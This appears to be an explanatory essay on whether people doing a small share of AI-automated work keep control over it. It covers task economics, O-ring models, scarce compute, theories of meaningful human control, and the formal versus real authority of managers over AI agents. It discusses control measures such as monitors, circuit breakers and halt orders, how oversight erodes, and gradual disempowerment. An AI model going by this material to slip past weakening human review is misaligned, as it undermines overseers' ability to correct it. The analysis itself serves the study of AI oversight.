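# Does keeping a small share of the work keep humans in control of AI?

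## Tasks, comparative advantage and what counts as control

Artificial intelligence (AI) is taking over more of the work in offices, laboratories and public administration. Economists have long studied how automation affects jobs and wages. A newer question, between economics and AI safety, is whether people who do only a small part of the work can still control it, meaning that they can decide what all of it is for, notice when it goes wrong, and stop it.

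At a press briefing in New York on 5 May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that if you automate 90 percent of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". On this view, the 10 percent expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei was recalling arguments by two economists, Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and that he also invoked Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that the slowest part of a process limits the speed of the whole. If a machine does a fraction *p* of a job instantly, the rest still takes 1 − *p* of the original time, so output per hour of human work rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is ten when *p* is 0.9.

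This was milder than most of what Amodei had said on the subject. In May 2025, according to Fortune (2026), he warned that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and by June 2026 he was issuing warnings again. He also followed up on the 90 percent remark, as quoted in The AI Corner's *Dario Amodei's full picture*: "eventually it gets close to 100%."

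Amodei was talking about jobs and output, which leaves open whether the people who do the 10 percent also steer the other 90. Some economic models suggest that the remaining human tasks gain value, for instance because one weak step can spoil a whole product (economists call this O-ring production). One could infer that influence comes with that value. Others reply that control depends on ownership and decision rights, and on whether the people with formal authority also have real authority over what happens. A more pessimistic view is that people have leverage for now but will eventually lose it. The bleakest forecast is gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any sudden takeover.

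### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, which are units of work that a firm can give to either a person or a machine. In the simplest version, the firm gives each task to whichever does it more cheaply. Technology then seldom eliminates a job all at once. It changes who does which tasks within the job, and this raises or lowers the human task share, the fraction of all tasks that people still do.

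Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out an influential form of this model in 2019. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans summarises its two main forces in *The Last Ten Per Cent*. Machines displace people from tasks they used to do, and innovation creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. Lower costs can also raise demand for the product, and so for the people who help to make it.

Gans applies this to Amodei's remark. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents may spend the time on strategy and the client's aims, so the service improves, the price falls and more clients come. Or there may be less legal work and fewer lawyers. Wages and employment can also move in opposite directions. If software automates an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the remaining work is harder and fewer people qualify for it, so pay can rise while jobs disappear. If it automates the most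 expert part instead, more people can do the rest, and employment may grow as pay falls.

In these examples, somebody other than the worker decides what the remaining job will be. Gans describes a radiologist whose hospital has brought in AI to read the images. The hospital may give the radiologist a broad role that combines talking to physicians with supervising the AI model, or it may hand the supervision to a specialist. Amodei made a similar point at the briefing when he said "Companies have a choice" between doing the same with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources. So even in the plain task model, doing a task is different from deciding how to divide up the tasks.

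### A worked example of comparative advantage

Comparative advantage is the usual explanation for why a firm would still leave work to people once AI is better at everything. People have a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less other work to do it than AI would, even if AI does every task better. A firm that needs analyses and approvals, for example, might still leave one of them to people.

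| | Analyses in an hour | Approvals in an hour | Cost of one approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 20 | 5 analyses |
| Person | 1 | 1 | 1 analysis |

The AI is a hundred times as fast as the person at analysis and twenty times as fast at approval. But each approval takes the AI as long as five analyses and takes the person only as long as one, so the person should do the approvals. If the firm needs eight approvals in an eight-hour day, the person can do them all while the AI completes 800 analyses. If the AI did the approvals instead, they would take it 24 minutes, leaving time for 760 analyses. The person would add eight, for a total of 768.

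The economics blogger Noah Smith builds on this idea in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may one day beat people at every task, but thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will still have well-paid work. Comparative advantage alone does not ensure good pay. In the example, an hour of the person's time saves the firm three minutes of the AI's. If the firm can rent more AI time at $2 an hour, it will pay the person at most ten cents for an hour of approving. If AI time costs $400 an hour, it will pay up to $20. A reader commenting on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a forum post about artificial general intelligence, makes the same objection, that comparative advantage guarantees a person work but not enough pay to live on.

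The example determines who does each task, but not who chose the subject of the analyses, what the person may refuse, or what happens after a refusal. The person approves the work because they give up fewer analyses per approval than the AI would. This does not by itself put them in command, although the word "approval" suggests it does. The calculated output would be the same if the person signed everything unread, and it would fall if they took more care. If each approval took the person six hours, they would give up six analyses for it, compared with the AI's five, and the firm would do better to let the AI approve its own work. The example leaves out the quality of approval, so a firm that values careful approval has to count that quality as part of its output.

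*What Will Remain for People to Do*, a paper published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives two reasons besides comparative advantage why tasks can stay with people. Customers may prefer that a human does the work, and some decisions seem to require a human's moral judgement. Of the three reasons, only the need for moral judgement keeps a person in place because of what that person might decide. If diners prefer a human waiter to a robot, the waiter keeps the task but gains no say over the restaurant.

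### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once launched. Campaigners argued that humans, not computers, should remain in control of, and morally responsible for, decisions to use lethal force. Many governments and scholars accepted the principle, but designers and policymakers had no detailed theory of what it required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

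They begin by arguing that having a human "in the loop" is not enough. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process but lacks the information and the options to influence it. They then set two necessary conditions. One, the tracking condition, is that the system must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. It must do so robustly, meaning that it would have acted differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. Their example is an image classifier that gave good results in telling wolves from huskies, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Good results are therefore weak evidence that a system is responding to anyone's reasons.

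The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do, and also understand that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will take the moral decisions, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though many people are involved, because no one person meets both requirements.

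Neither condition refers to how much of the work people do. A commander who takes no part in an attack can in principle control it by using the weapon only where it will behave as intended.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) starts with what people want before turning to the machine. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. This requires four things: setting goals and resetting them as circumstances change; a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening; enough capacity to cope with obstacles; and subordinate parts whose own goals fit the main one well enough. It does not require controlling every step. For example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered without deciding how a driver handles the truck.

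This definition is too loose for the present question in one respect: it doesn't require a human to be in control. Chin and colleagues count companies among the things that can set goals, and they allow that an AI system might be another. A firm could therefore be "in control" even if no human in it understood or could change what it did. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rule this out by requiring that the system respond to human reasons. But they developed their account with weapons and cars in mind, and control of an economy also requires what Chin and colleagues add, the ability to change goals repeatedly and to keep that ability.

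Together the two accounts support a test with four parts. People have meaningful control over AI-run work to the extent that:

1. they understand enough of it to judge it;
2. they can change its aim or stop it;
3. the outcomes respond when they do;
4. they can go on doing all of this over time.

The person in the worked example has trouble with part 1 from the start. In the hour that one approval takes, the AI finishes a hundred analyses, and the person could redo only one of them in that time. Any real understanding therefore has to come from something other than repeating the work.

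In practice, approval procedures can fail in simpler ways. In May 2026, Starbucks in South Korea launched a tumbler promotion on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre. Many people read its slogan, reportedly produced by a generative AI tool, as mocking the country's democracy movement, and the chief executive lost the job. According to press reports that Chin and colleagues cite, seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. Someone apparently added the slogan later without submitting it for approval.

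Part 4 is included because people can lose the ability to supervise. Chin and colleagues cite randomised trials in which people solved problems with an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. On fractions, they then solved 57 percent of the test problems, compared with 73 percent for people who had never had the assistant. The trials tested a short exercise rather than years of professional work, so they are suggestive at most. Still, a supervisor who meets the other three parts today may not meet them after several years of leaving the underlying work to the AI.

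### Whose control?

The result of the test depends on which people it refers to. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave this open. In their account, the relevant reasons may be those of operators, designers, legislators or others, and a system under meaningful human control may still serve bad ends. Chin and colleagues hold that one must always ask who is in control and at what level. A worker may control one step of a process, owners may control the firm's direction, and citizens may set limits on the firm through elections and law. Any of these groups can lose control while the others keep it.

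The answer matters most when the group is very small. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that his main fear about fully autonomous weapons is too few "fingers on the button". One person or a handful could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Today's autocrats depend on humans to carry out their orders, and there are some orders humans will not carry out. In Amodei's scenario people are still in control in the plainest sense, since somebody gives the orders and the machines obey, but the check that came from needing many people to do the work is gone. He also lists AI companies among the possible abusers of such power, and doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent abuses such as fraud, is adequate to govern them.

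A claim that "humans" will remain in control may therefore be true of only a few executives. Amodei treats the displacement of workers and the concentration of economic power as separate problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the other. For example, retraining might return every displaced lawyer to paid work without giving any of them control over what the AI systems do.

### Four meanings of leverage

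Amodei had already made the 90 percent argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In a passage quoted by the website Societas, he predicts that "the other 10% will cause humans to become highly leveraged" and raise their pay. People use the word "leverage" to mean at least four things, and much of the disagreement about human control comes from switching between these meanings.

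In the strict sense, a task's leverage is how much total output changes when the quantity or quality of that task changes a little. Economists call this the task's marginal product. Suppose the firm in the example releases analyses in batches of a hundred, each batch needs an approval, and finished batches are waiting for one. One more approval then releases a hundred analyses, so approval has high leverage.

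Approving analyses does not guarantee high pay. If thousands of people can do it equally well, competition among them holds down their wages, no matter how many analyses each approval releases.

Bargaining power is a worker's ability to win better terms by threatening to withhold work, and it depends on what the firm would do without that worker. It can fall even as the work becomes more valuable. Gans points out that once full automation becomes credible, a worker's contribution may become more valuable while the firm's alternative to employing that worker also improves.

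Control over direction means deciding what the work is for. The delivery company described by Chin and colleagues shows how this differs from other kinds of control. If the company's payment algorithm reduces drivers' earnings, the drivers may form a union and win better pay and more freedom in how they work, but the company still decides which parcels to carry and where to send them. Workers can sometimes use their bargaining power to gain a say in such decisions, for example by striking over the introduction of new machines instead of wages, but they have to choose to use it that way, and their threat has to remain credible. Someone can also control direction without doing any of the work. A shareholder with a majority of the votes may do no work for the firm and draw no wage from it, but still be able to replace the board that sets its aims.

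## The case that the remaining human tasks become more valuable

Economists who expect people to do well out of AI usually start by arguing that automation raises the leverage of the tasks people keep, meaning that a small change in one of those tasks has a larger effect on total output. In a 2015 passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022) reproduces, the economist David Autor argues that most work needs several kinds of input and that improving one does not remove the need for the others, so faster or cheaper machines make the remaining human steps more valuable.

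### One weak step

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after a rubber seal called an O-ring failed. Michael Kremer took the name for a model of production that he published in 1993. In the model, a product needs *n* tasks, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and output is all the qualities multiplied together:

Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If any task has quality zero, the product is worthless, however well people did the rest. Small differences in quality also multiply across tasks, so ten tasks at quality 0.90 give an output of 0.35, while ten at 0.95 give 0.60. The gain from improving one task depends on the quality of all the others, so a careful worker adds more alongside good colleagues or machines than alongside bad ones. Economists call such tasks quality complements.

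Most measures of how far AI threatens a job add up the tasks AI could do to estimate their share of the job, and people tend to read a higher share as a greater threat. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead follows Kremer in multiplying the quality of the tasks together. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks of a job. When the firm gives some of them to machines of a given quality, the worker spends the freed time on the remaining tasks and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

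### A ten-task example

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than theirs. A job has ten tasks. If a person spends a share *t* of the day on a task, its quality is 1 − 0.01/*t*, which is 0.90 for a tenth of the day and 0.99 for the whole day.

| Who does the work | Quality of each human task | Output | Gain from one more point of quality on one human task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person does all ten tasks | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.0039 |
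| Machines of quality 0.90 do nine, a person does one | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.0039 |
| Machines of quality 0.99 do nine, a person does one | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.0091 |

A one-point gain in human quality is worth about 2.4 times as much with the better machines as with machines of quality 0.90, even though the person does only a tenth of the tasks.

In the middle row, the machines are no better than the person was, so the rise from 0.35 to 0.38 comes entirely from the person having more time to focus on the last task. The much bigger rise to 0.90 comes from better machines.

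Focusing on fewer tasks can raise output by more than this if quality depends more strongly on time. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas describes the Gans and Goldfarb model with quality proportional to time, so that spending twice as long on a task makes the result twice as good. If a machine takes over one task out of ten, the person does each of the other nine about 11 percent better. The model multiplies the tasks' qualities together, so the nine tasks' combined contribution to output grows by a factor of 2.6. Output rises even if the machine does its task only 39 percent as well as the person did. But a lawyer with ten times as long to prepare for a negotiation is unlikely to negotiate ten times as well, so assuming proportional quality probably overstates the effect for most jobs.

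The table also assumes that no machine can do the tenth task. If one could do it at 0.99, the firm would get the same output of 0.90 with nobody in the job. The person's care would still be valuable in the sense that a careless person would ruin the product, but the firm would not need a person to do the task well.

### What follows for jobs and pay

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, automating one task changes the return to automating the others, so judging task by task what a machine could replace gives misleading answers. Firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when the machines improve smoothly. Labour income in the model can rise when machines take over part of a job, because the machines raise the value of the bottleneck tasks that people still do.

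The ten-task example can show why firms automate several tasks at once. Suppose an output of 1 is worth one dollar and machines of quality 0.99 rent for 7.9 cents per task. One machine adds 7.5 cents, so renting it loses money, as does renting any larger number. At 7.8 cents, one machine still loses money, but four together add 31.4 cents and cost 31.2. A drop of a tenth of a cent in the rent therefore takes the firm from automating nothing to automating four of its ten tasks. A workplace that has automated nothing so far may be close to automating a lot.

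Higher output per worker does not necessarily create more jobs. Imas describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker can then make ten, and customers buy about as many as before, the firm needs only one worker. It will hire more people only if lower prices increase sales more than proportionally.

The number of tasks in a job also matters. Automating one task out of twenty saves a firm some of a worker's time, but automating the only remaining task saves the whole salary, so firms will spend more to do it. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, than about management consultants, although standard exposure measures rank the consultants higher. When a job has already shrunk to a tenth of its tasks, the remaining work may be more valuable, but the employer also has more to gain from automating it.

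Optimists often cite radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do the work better within five years, or perhaps ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that more than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, and that radiologists are in greater demand than before. Part of the demand comes from an ageing population. So radiology is good evidence that a job can survive the automation of some of its tasks, but weaker evidence that automation made the remaining tasks more valuable.

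Even where the remaining work gains value, the benefit may go to a few senior people. In *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, Gans (2026) finds that keeping tasks together in one job can protect the top position while the firm eliminates the less expert role that included the automated task.

### Weak links across the economy

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. The tasks in their model are also complements, though less strictly than in Kremer's. Doing more of one task can make up for a shortfall in another, but only partly. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Jones and Tonetti set at 0.5. With any value below 1, output stays finite even if machines do an infinite amount of some tasks, because people still have to do the others. They call the tasks that hold output back weak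 links.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and all tasks count equally, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of each task. Suppose machines do an unlimited amount of 90 percent of the tasks, and people do as much of the other 10 percent as before. Output then rises tenfold and stops there, the same factor that Amdahl's law gives for Amodei's 90 percent. If the displaced workers all move into the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output rises tenfold again. After that, it can grow only if people get better at their tasks, there are more workers, or machines take over more of the work.

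To find out how much this has mattered in the past, Jones and Tonetti use American data from 1950 to 2023. They start from total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain, which rose by 1.2 percent a year in private business. They divide it into a baseline, which covers people getting better at tasks and other general improvements, and a boost from machines improving faster than people. The boost applies only to tasks that machines do, so they weight it by the share of income that goes to capital, about 35 percent:

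productivity growth = baseline + capital share × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Switching a task from a person to a machine adds nothing at first, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, because machines improve at the task faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference has been at least 5 percentage points a year. They also calculate that if firms had handed no new tasks to machines after 1950, essentially all of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. The tasks still done by people would have limited overall growth, even as the machines already in use kept improving.

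The weakest part of this work is its estimate of how fast firms automated tasks. No official statistics record the rate, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to estimate it, and they warn that their results could change when they improve the estimate. With the averages for private business, their formula implies that machines improved at least 5.1 percentage points a year faster than people if firms automated 1.5 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and at least 2.3 points faster if firms automated 1 percent.

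Jones and Tonetti then run the model forward, with automation speeding up research as well as production. Growth accelerates slowly for at least 75 years and reaches 5 percent a year or more. By 2040 output is only 4 percent higher than it would have been without the acceleration, and by 2060 it is 19 percent higher.

The long-run outcome depends on whether machines ever take over the last tasks. If they do, capital ends up with all the income and growth becomes explosive. If a small set of tasks always stays with people, the labour share rises to 100 percent and growth slows to the rate at which people improve. On a path in between, capital's share stays constant. Output per person is similar on all three paths for the first 75 years, so people living through those decades could not tell from growth figures alone whether labour's share of income was heading towards 100 percent or zero.

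The labour share can reach 100 percent in an economy where machines do nearly all the work, because machine output becomes so abundant that it is almost worthless. Nearly all spending then goes to the scarce work that humans still do. Jones and Tonetti point to a small version of this in computing. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of income paid to computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent.

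These simulations assume that automation continues roughly as it has in the past. Jones has since worked on faster scenarios, in Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and economic growth reaches 15 percent a year. The labour share falls from 60 percent to 45, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers have no job. Workers as a group need not be poorer, since the economy only has to grow by a third to offset their smaller share, which takes about two years at 15 percent growth. But the unemployed would not share in the gain unless somebody redistributed it.

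### The argument from scarce computing power

The O-ring and weak-link arguments assume that there are some tasks machines can't do, or can't do well enough. Noah Smith's argument doesn't need this assumption, because it relies on the fact that AI needs computing power ("compute"), which is limited at any given time.

In Noah Smith's example on Noahpinion, an AI can use a certain amount of compute to produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 of value in the same hour. It still makes sense for the human to see the patient, because using the AI would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

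Many readers told Smith that compute will become so cheap that nobody will have to choose where to use AI. He replies that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society wants more from AI, so the value of its best uses keeps rising. As long as people have to choose, using AI on lesser work means losing the more valuable work it could have done. This is a good answer to the claim that the loss will fall to zero, but it does not establish that AI time will stay expensive compared with a human wage, which is what people's pay depends on.

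Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, gives the comparison as a rule. A person does a task *j* whenever

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

where *w* is the wage, *c* is the price of a unit of compute, and *L(j)* and *A(j)* are how much of the task a worker and a unit of compute can do. Each side is the cost of getting the task done once. If AI becomes ten times as productive at everything and the price of compute stays the same, the highest wage at which people can keep their tasks falls by nine tenths.

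Hendrickson argues that prices would change. Better AI increases demand for compute and reduces demand for labour, so compute becomes more expensive relative to wages, and running more AI agents raises its price further. This continues until people are again cheaper than AI for some tasks. As the economy grows, people also divide work more finely and invent new products, both of which create new tasks.

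### Enough work, but enough pay?

In Hendrickson's account, people keep their comparative advantage because their wages fall relative to the price of compute. He himself raises the objection that wages might have to fall to subsistence level.

He replies that firms can invest in automation or in new tasks that need human labour, and that they choose whichever is more profitable. As labour becomes relatively cheap, firms have more reason to find new uses for it. This should slow the fall in wages, but whether wages stop falling before they reach subsistence depends on how many new uses exist.

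Others reply that a very rich society would pay people well for the work they still do. Smith imagines income per person reaching $10 million a year, when rich people would readily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment. Albrecht (2026), in *You are not a horse*, asks where people spend the money that automation saves them. Demand for human labour would vanish only if none of the money people spent went to a worker at any point in the supply chain. So far, spending has moved towards services, which tend to use more labour. The American industries that buy the most software also pay a larger share of their income to workers (67 percent) than those that buy the least (55 percent).

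Albrecht also calculates how low the labour share could go. Suppose AI takes over 85 percent of the economy entirely, and people spend the other 15 percent on things like elder care, surgery and live performance, which are at least 30 percent human labour. The labour share is then at least 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percent. He calls this the lowest possible bound, but it holds only if people keep spending 15 percent of their money that way. At a 4.5 percent share, the economy would have to be about 13 times as large to pay workers in total what a 60 percent share pays them now.

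The economist Philip Trammell doubts that the 15 percent would last. Albrecht reports that Trammell compares human services to original Coca-Cola, whose share of the American soda market fell from half to less than a fifth as rival drinks multiplied, although many people still liked it. AI could similarly keep inventing products that compete with human ones. Albrecht answers that this would have to happen in every labour-intensive field at once, and cites experiments on exclusivity. When people learned that others could not buy an identical item, the value of human-made art rose by 44 percent and that of AI-made art by 21 percent. These art experiments are weak evidence about spending on nursing or teaching over several decades.

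Good pay in the remaining jobs would also not guarantee good pay for most people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy close to full automation, in which total labour income and the number of human jobs shrink at the same rate. Average income per remaining job can hold steady, or even grow without limit, while total labour income collapses. If one job in a hundred survived at today's pay, average earnings across the whole workforce would fall to 1 percent of their current level. In contrast, Fortune (2026) reports that in Pascual Restrepo's analysis of scarce compute, average wages rise even as labour's relative role shrinks.

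High employment would not be conclusive evidence either. Imas, summarising an essay written with Andrew Koh and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, expects AI's effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment.

Smith thinks the larger danger is that AI will compete with people for energy and land, which people also need, unlike compute. Horses' comparative advantage in pulling things did not save them once the land and human effort they required had more profitable uses. Similarly, the owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or food. Smith thinks the difficulty of making chips may prevent this, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years. If it does not, he expects governments to step in. In 2026 he described his argument as a case for some limit on data centres.

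If decent wages depend on a government that is able and willing to restrain the owners of AI, people must already have political control to keep their wages, so those wages cannot be the source of their control.

### From value to steering

The economic arguments so far are about output and pay. Some people who hold this view also suggest, often in passing, that the valuable human tasks are the ones that direct the rest. Gans expects judgement to remain a bottleneck in medicine, management and professional services. Econlib describes scarce compute as turning machines into instruments that "amplify human judgment". Smith (2026), in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs*, writes that software engineers now write less code and spend more time working out what to ask AI for and checking that the result is what they want.

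The argument is that a machine can do a task once somebody has specified it, but somebody still has to choose what is worth doing and judge whether the result is good enough. Whoever makes those choices decides what all the other work is for. The O-ring model adds a reason for employers to want those choices made well. If poor judgement spoils all the work that depends on it, a firm gains by giving the person responsible time to study the problem, and automation frees that time. Albrecht makes a related argument about surgery, aviation and structural engineering, where an error can cost far more than cheap production saves. He argues that the cost of each working unit is what matters in these fields, and he expects human-supervised production to win even if AI becomes very cheap.

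But the O-ring formula treats directing the work like any other part of it. In the ten-task example, the person's leverage is the same whether the tenth task is choosing the product or packing it. Under the scarce-compute argument, AI is used wherever it adds the most value, and people do the work that isn't worth the compute. If AI becomes better than people at deciding what a firm should do, and making those decisions is the most valuable use of the compute, then the same reasoning that explains why the human doctor stays employed implies that AI would make the decisions.

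More valuable tasks let people steer the work only if those tasks include setting its aims, and if the people doing them have enough knowledge and authority for their choices to take effect. Neither condition follows from these models. The software engineers, for example, steer their work if they choose its goals and can recognise code that fails to meet them. But they may be well paid without steering anything if they mostly pick from options that an AI has drawn up, or carry out aims that their employer has set.

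## The case that control rests on ownership and decision rights

Shareholders do almost none of a large company's work, and voters do almost none of a government's, yet both can replace the people in charge. Some writers on AI expect human control to work the same way. On this view, people can keep steering AI-run work, however little of it they do themselves, as long as they hold the rights to set its aims, refuse its results and stop it.

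The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a detailed version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, or its ability to change the world around it. The usual worry is that growing capability leads to growing power, and then to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to take the growth of power for granted and try to give AI systems aims that match human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect capability to keep growing, but they think people can stop it from turning into dangerous power by limiting what the systems are allowed to do.

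### Control by design

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to control AI systems with methods from engineering and computer security rather than have a person approve every action. Requiring approval for everything would lose most of the benefit of automation, and they expect the person either to approve actions without checking them or to lose out to a less careful competitor. Under their approach, auditors test a system before a firm uses it and periodically afterwards. Monitoring software alerts a person when the system behaves unexpectedly, and a circuit breaker shuts it down when some measurement passes a set limit. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to the data and tools its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible so that people can undo mistakes.

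None of this requires people to have a comparative advantage in anything. In the earlier example, the firm did better by letting the AI approve its own work once each approval took the person six hours. A law requiring human approval would keep the person approving the work, but the firm would give up one analysis for each approval.

A competitor in a country without that law would not have to do the analysis. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They cite self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo leads the market, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They also concede that companies in many industries have cut corners on safety when somebody else bore the consequences, and that only regulation stopped them. The car example probably makes their argument look stronger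 than it is, since a crash is public and a regulator can take the cars off the road. Few people would notice if an AI system slowly made a company's loan decisions worse. Narayanan and Kapoor do not cover military AI.

They predict that controlling AI and specifying what it should do will make up a growing share of human work, much as factory workers now monitor assembly lines and program robots. The economics blogger Arnold Kling, in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes Narayanan as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely. People will keep the tasks they can't specify this way, including working out what to do next, because of "unknown unknowns". This is a prudential reason for keeping a task, and it could apply even if an AI system did the task better than people on average.

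The forum post *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* questions the comparison between AI and the Industrial Revolution. When machines took over muscle work, people moved to brain work, and it is unclear where they would move if machines took over that too. This is a good objection to the prediction that most people will be employed in controlling AI. It is a weaker objection to the claim that some people will stay in control, because directors don't hold their position on a company's board by being better than the staff at their jobs. But directors do need to understand enough to judge the staff's proposals.

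Narayanan's later work is partly about how to make that possible. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) argues that AI can develop in several directions and that researchers put too much effort into replacing people. It proposes "white box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that people can step in before the work is finished. Unger and Narayanan think coding agents would replace software engineers if they produced only finished programs that no engineer could read, whereas agents that write readable code amplify what engineers can do. To build white box agents for law or medicine, developers need step-by-step records of how lawyers and doctors work. Some companies already collect such records, often to automate the work completely. The same records can serve either purpose, and the companies that hold them choose which.

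In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) urged machine learning researchers to set clear boundaries on what they hand over to AI. He argued that jobs will change radically but that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) likewise expect the pace of AI's impact to depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They say institutions provide stability but need serious reform. If they are right about the pace, governments and firms have time to write rules that keep people in control.

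### Halt orders, release reviews and a proposed agreement

Some organisations have started to write such rules. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

The halt order gives people one part of meaningful control, the ability to stop the work. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. If a model's results are subtly wrong and nobody notices for a month, nobody will order a halt until then.

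A release review holds back a release until somebody approves it, so it doesn't depend on people noticing a problem in time. Its value depends on what evidence the reviewers see, who prepared that evidence, and whether the reviewers are in a position to say no. OpenAI also set both rules itself, and a company can usually change its own rules.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will seek an agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. A binding agreement could stop competitors from gaining an advantage by giving up human control, which no company's rule can do. So far it is only a proposal, and it leaves open whether the humans in control would be an elected parliament or a single ruler.

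### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied for decades whether rights like these amount to control. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals.

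Their model has a principal, such as a manager, and an agent, such as a subordinate who looks for projects on the manager's behalf. At first neither knows how any project would turn out, and some would turn out very badly. Each chooses how much effort to spend finding out. The principal becomes fully informed with probability E, and the agent with probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing.

An informed principal picks the project they like best, whatever the agent proposes. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because it has some chance of suiting them too and picking another project blindly could turn out much worse. The principal can expect

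E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of the principal's effort

where B is the value of the principal's favourite project. The factor α, which Aghion and Tirole call congruence, measures how much of that value the agent's favourite project brings the principal on average. In the simplest case it is the chance that both have the same favourite.

Suppose an AI agent always has a proposal to make (e = 1), its favourite project is also the manager's favourite 60 percent of the time, and the manager has time to study 50 proposals a month. The firm then goes from one agent to ten.

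| | One agent | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals in a month | 100 | 1,000 |
| Proposals the manager studies | 50 (half) | 50 (5 percent) |
| Proposals the manager would overrule if informed | 40 | 400 |
| Proposals the manager does overrule | 20 | 20 |
| Unwanted proposals that go ahead | 20 | 380 |
| Results that match the manager's own choice | 80 percent | 62 percent |

Out of every hundred proposals, the manager overrules 20 in the first case and two in the second, with ten agents. In both cases the manager has the same rights, studies 50 proposals a month and vetoes 20. If the manager reviewed nothing, 60 percent of the results would still match their choice, so with ten agents their work adds only two percentage points.

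In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager keeps learning until the benefit of learning a little more, (1 − αe) × B, no longer exceeds its cost. With several agents, that cost depends on how much the manager learns in total. If it rises in proportion to the total, the manager's total effort stays the same as agents are added, as in the table. The benefit of learning falls as the agent becomes better informed. With α at 0.6, raising e from 0.5 to 1 cuts the benefit from 0.7B to 0.4B. The manager therefore checks a more capable agent less, even if the agent's aims are no closer to the manager's. The manager also checks urgent decisions less.

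With human subordinates, this loss of control has a benefit. People put more effort into finding good projects when they expect the boss to leave them alone, and Aghion and Tirole show that a firm therefore benefits from overloading its managers somewhat. An AI system won't necessarily work less hard when a manager often overrules it. If it doesn't, the only drawback of close control is the managers' time it takes, so keeping control is easier to justify than it is with people.

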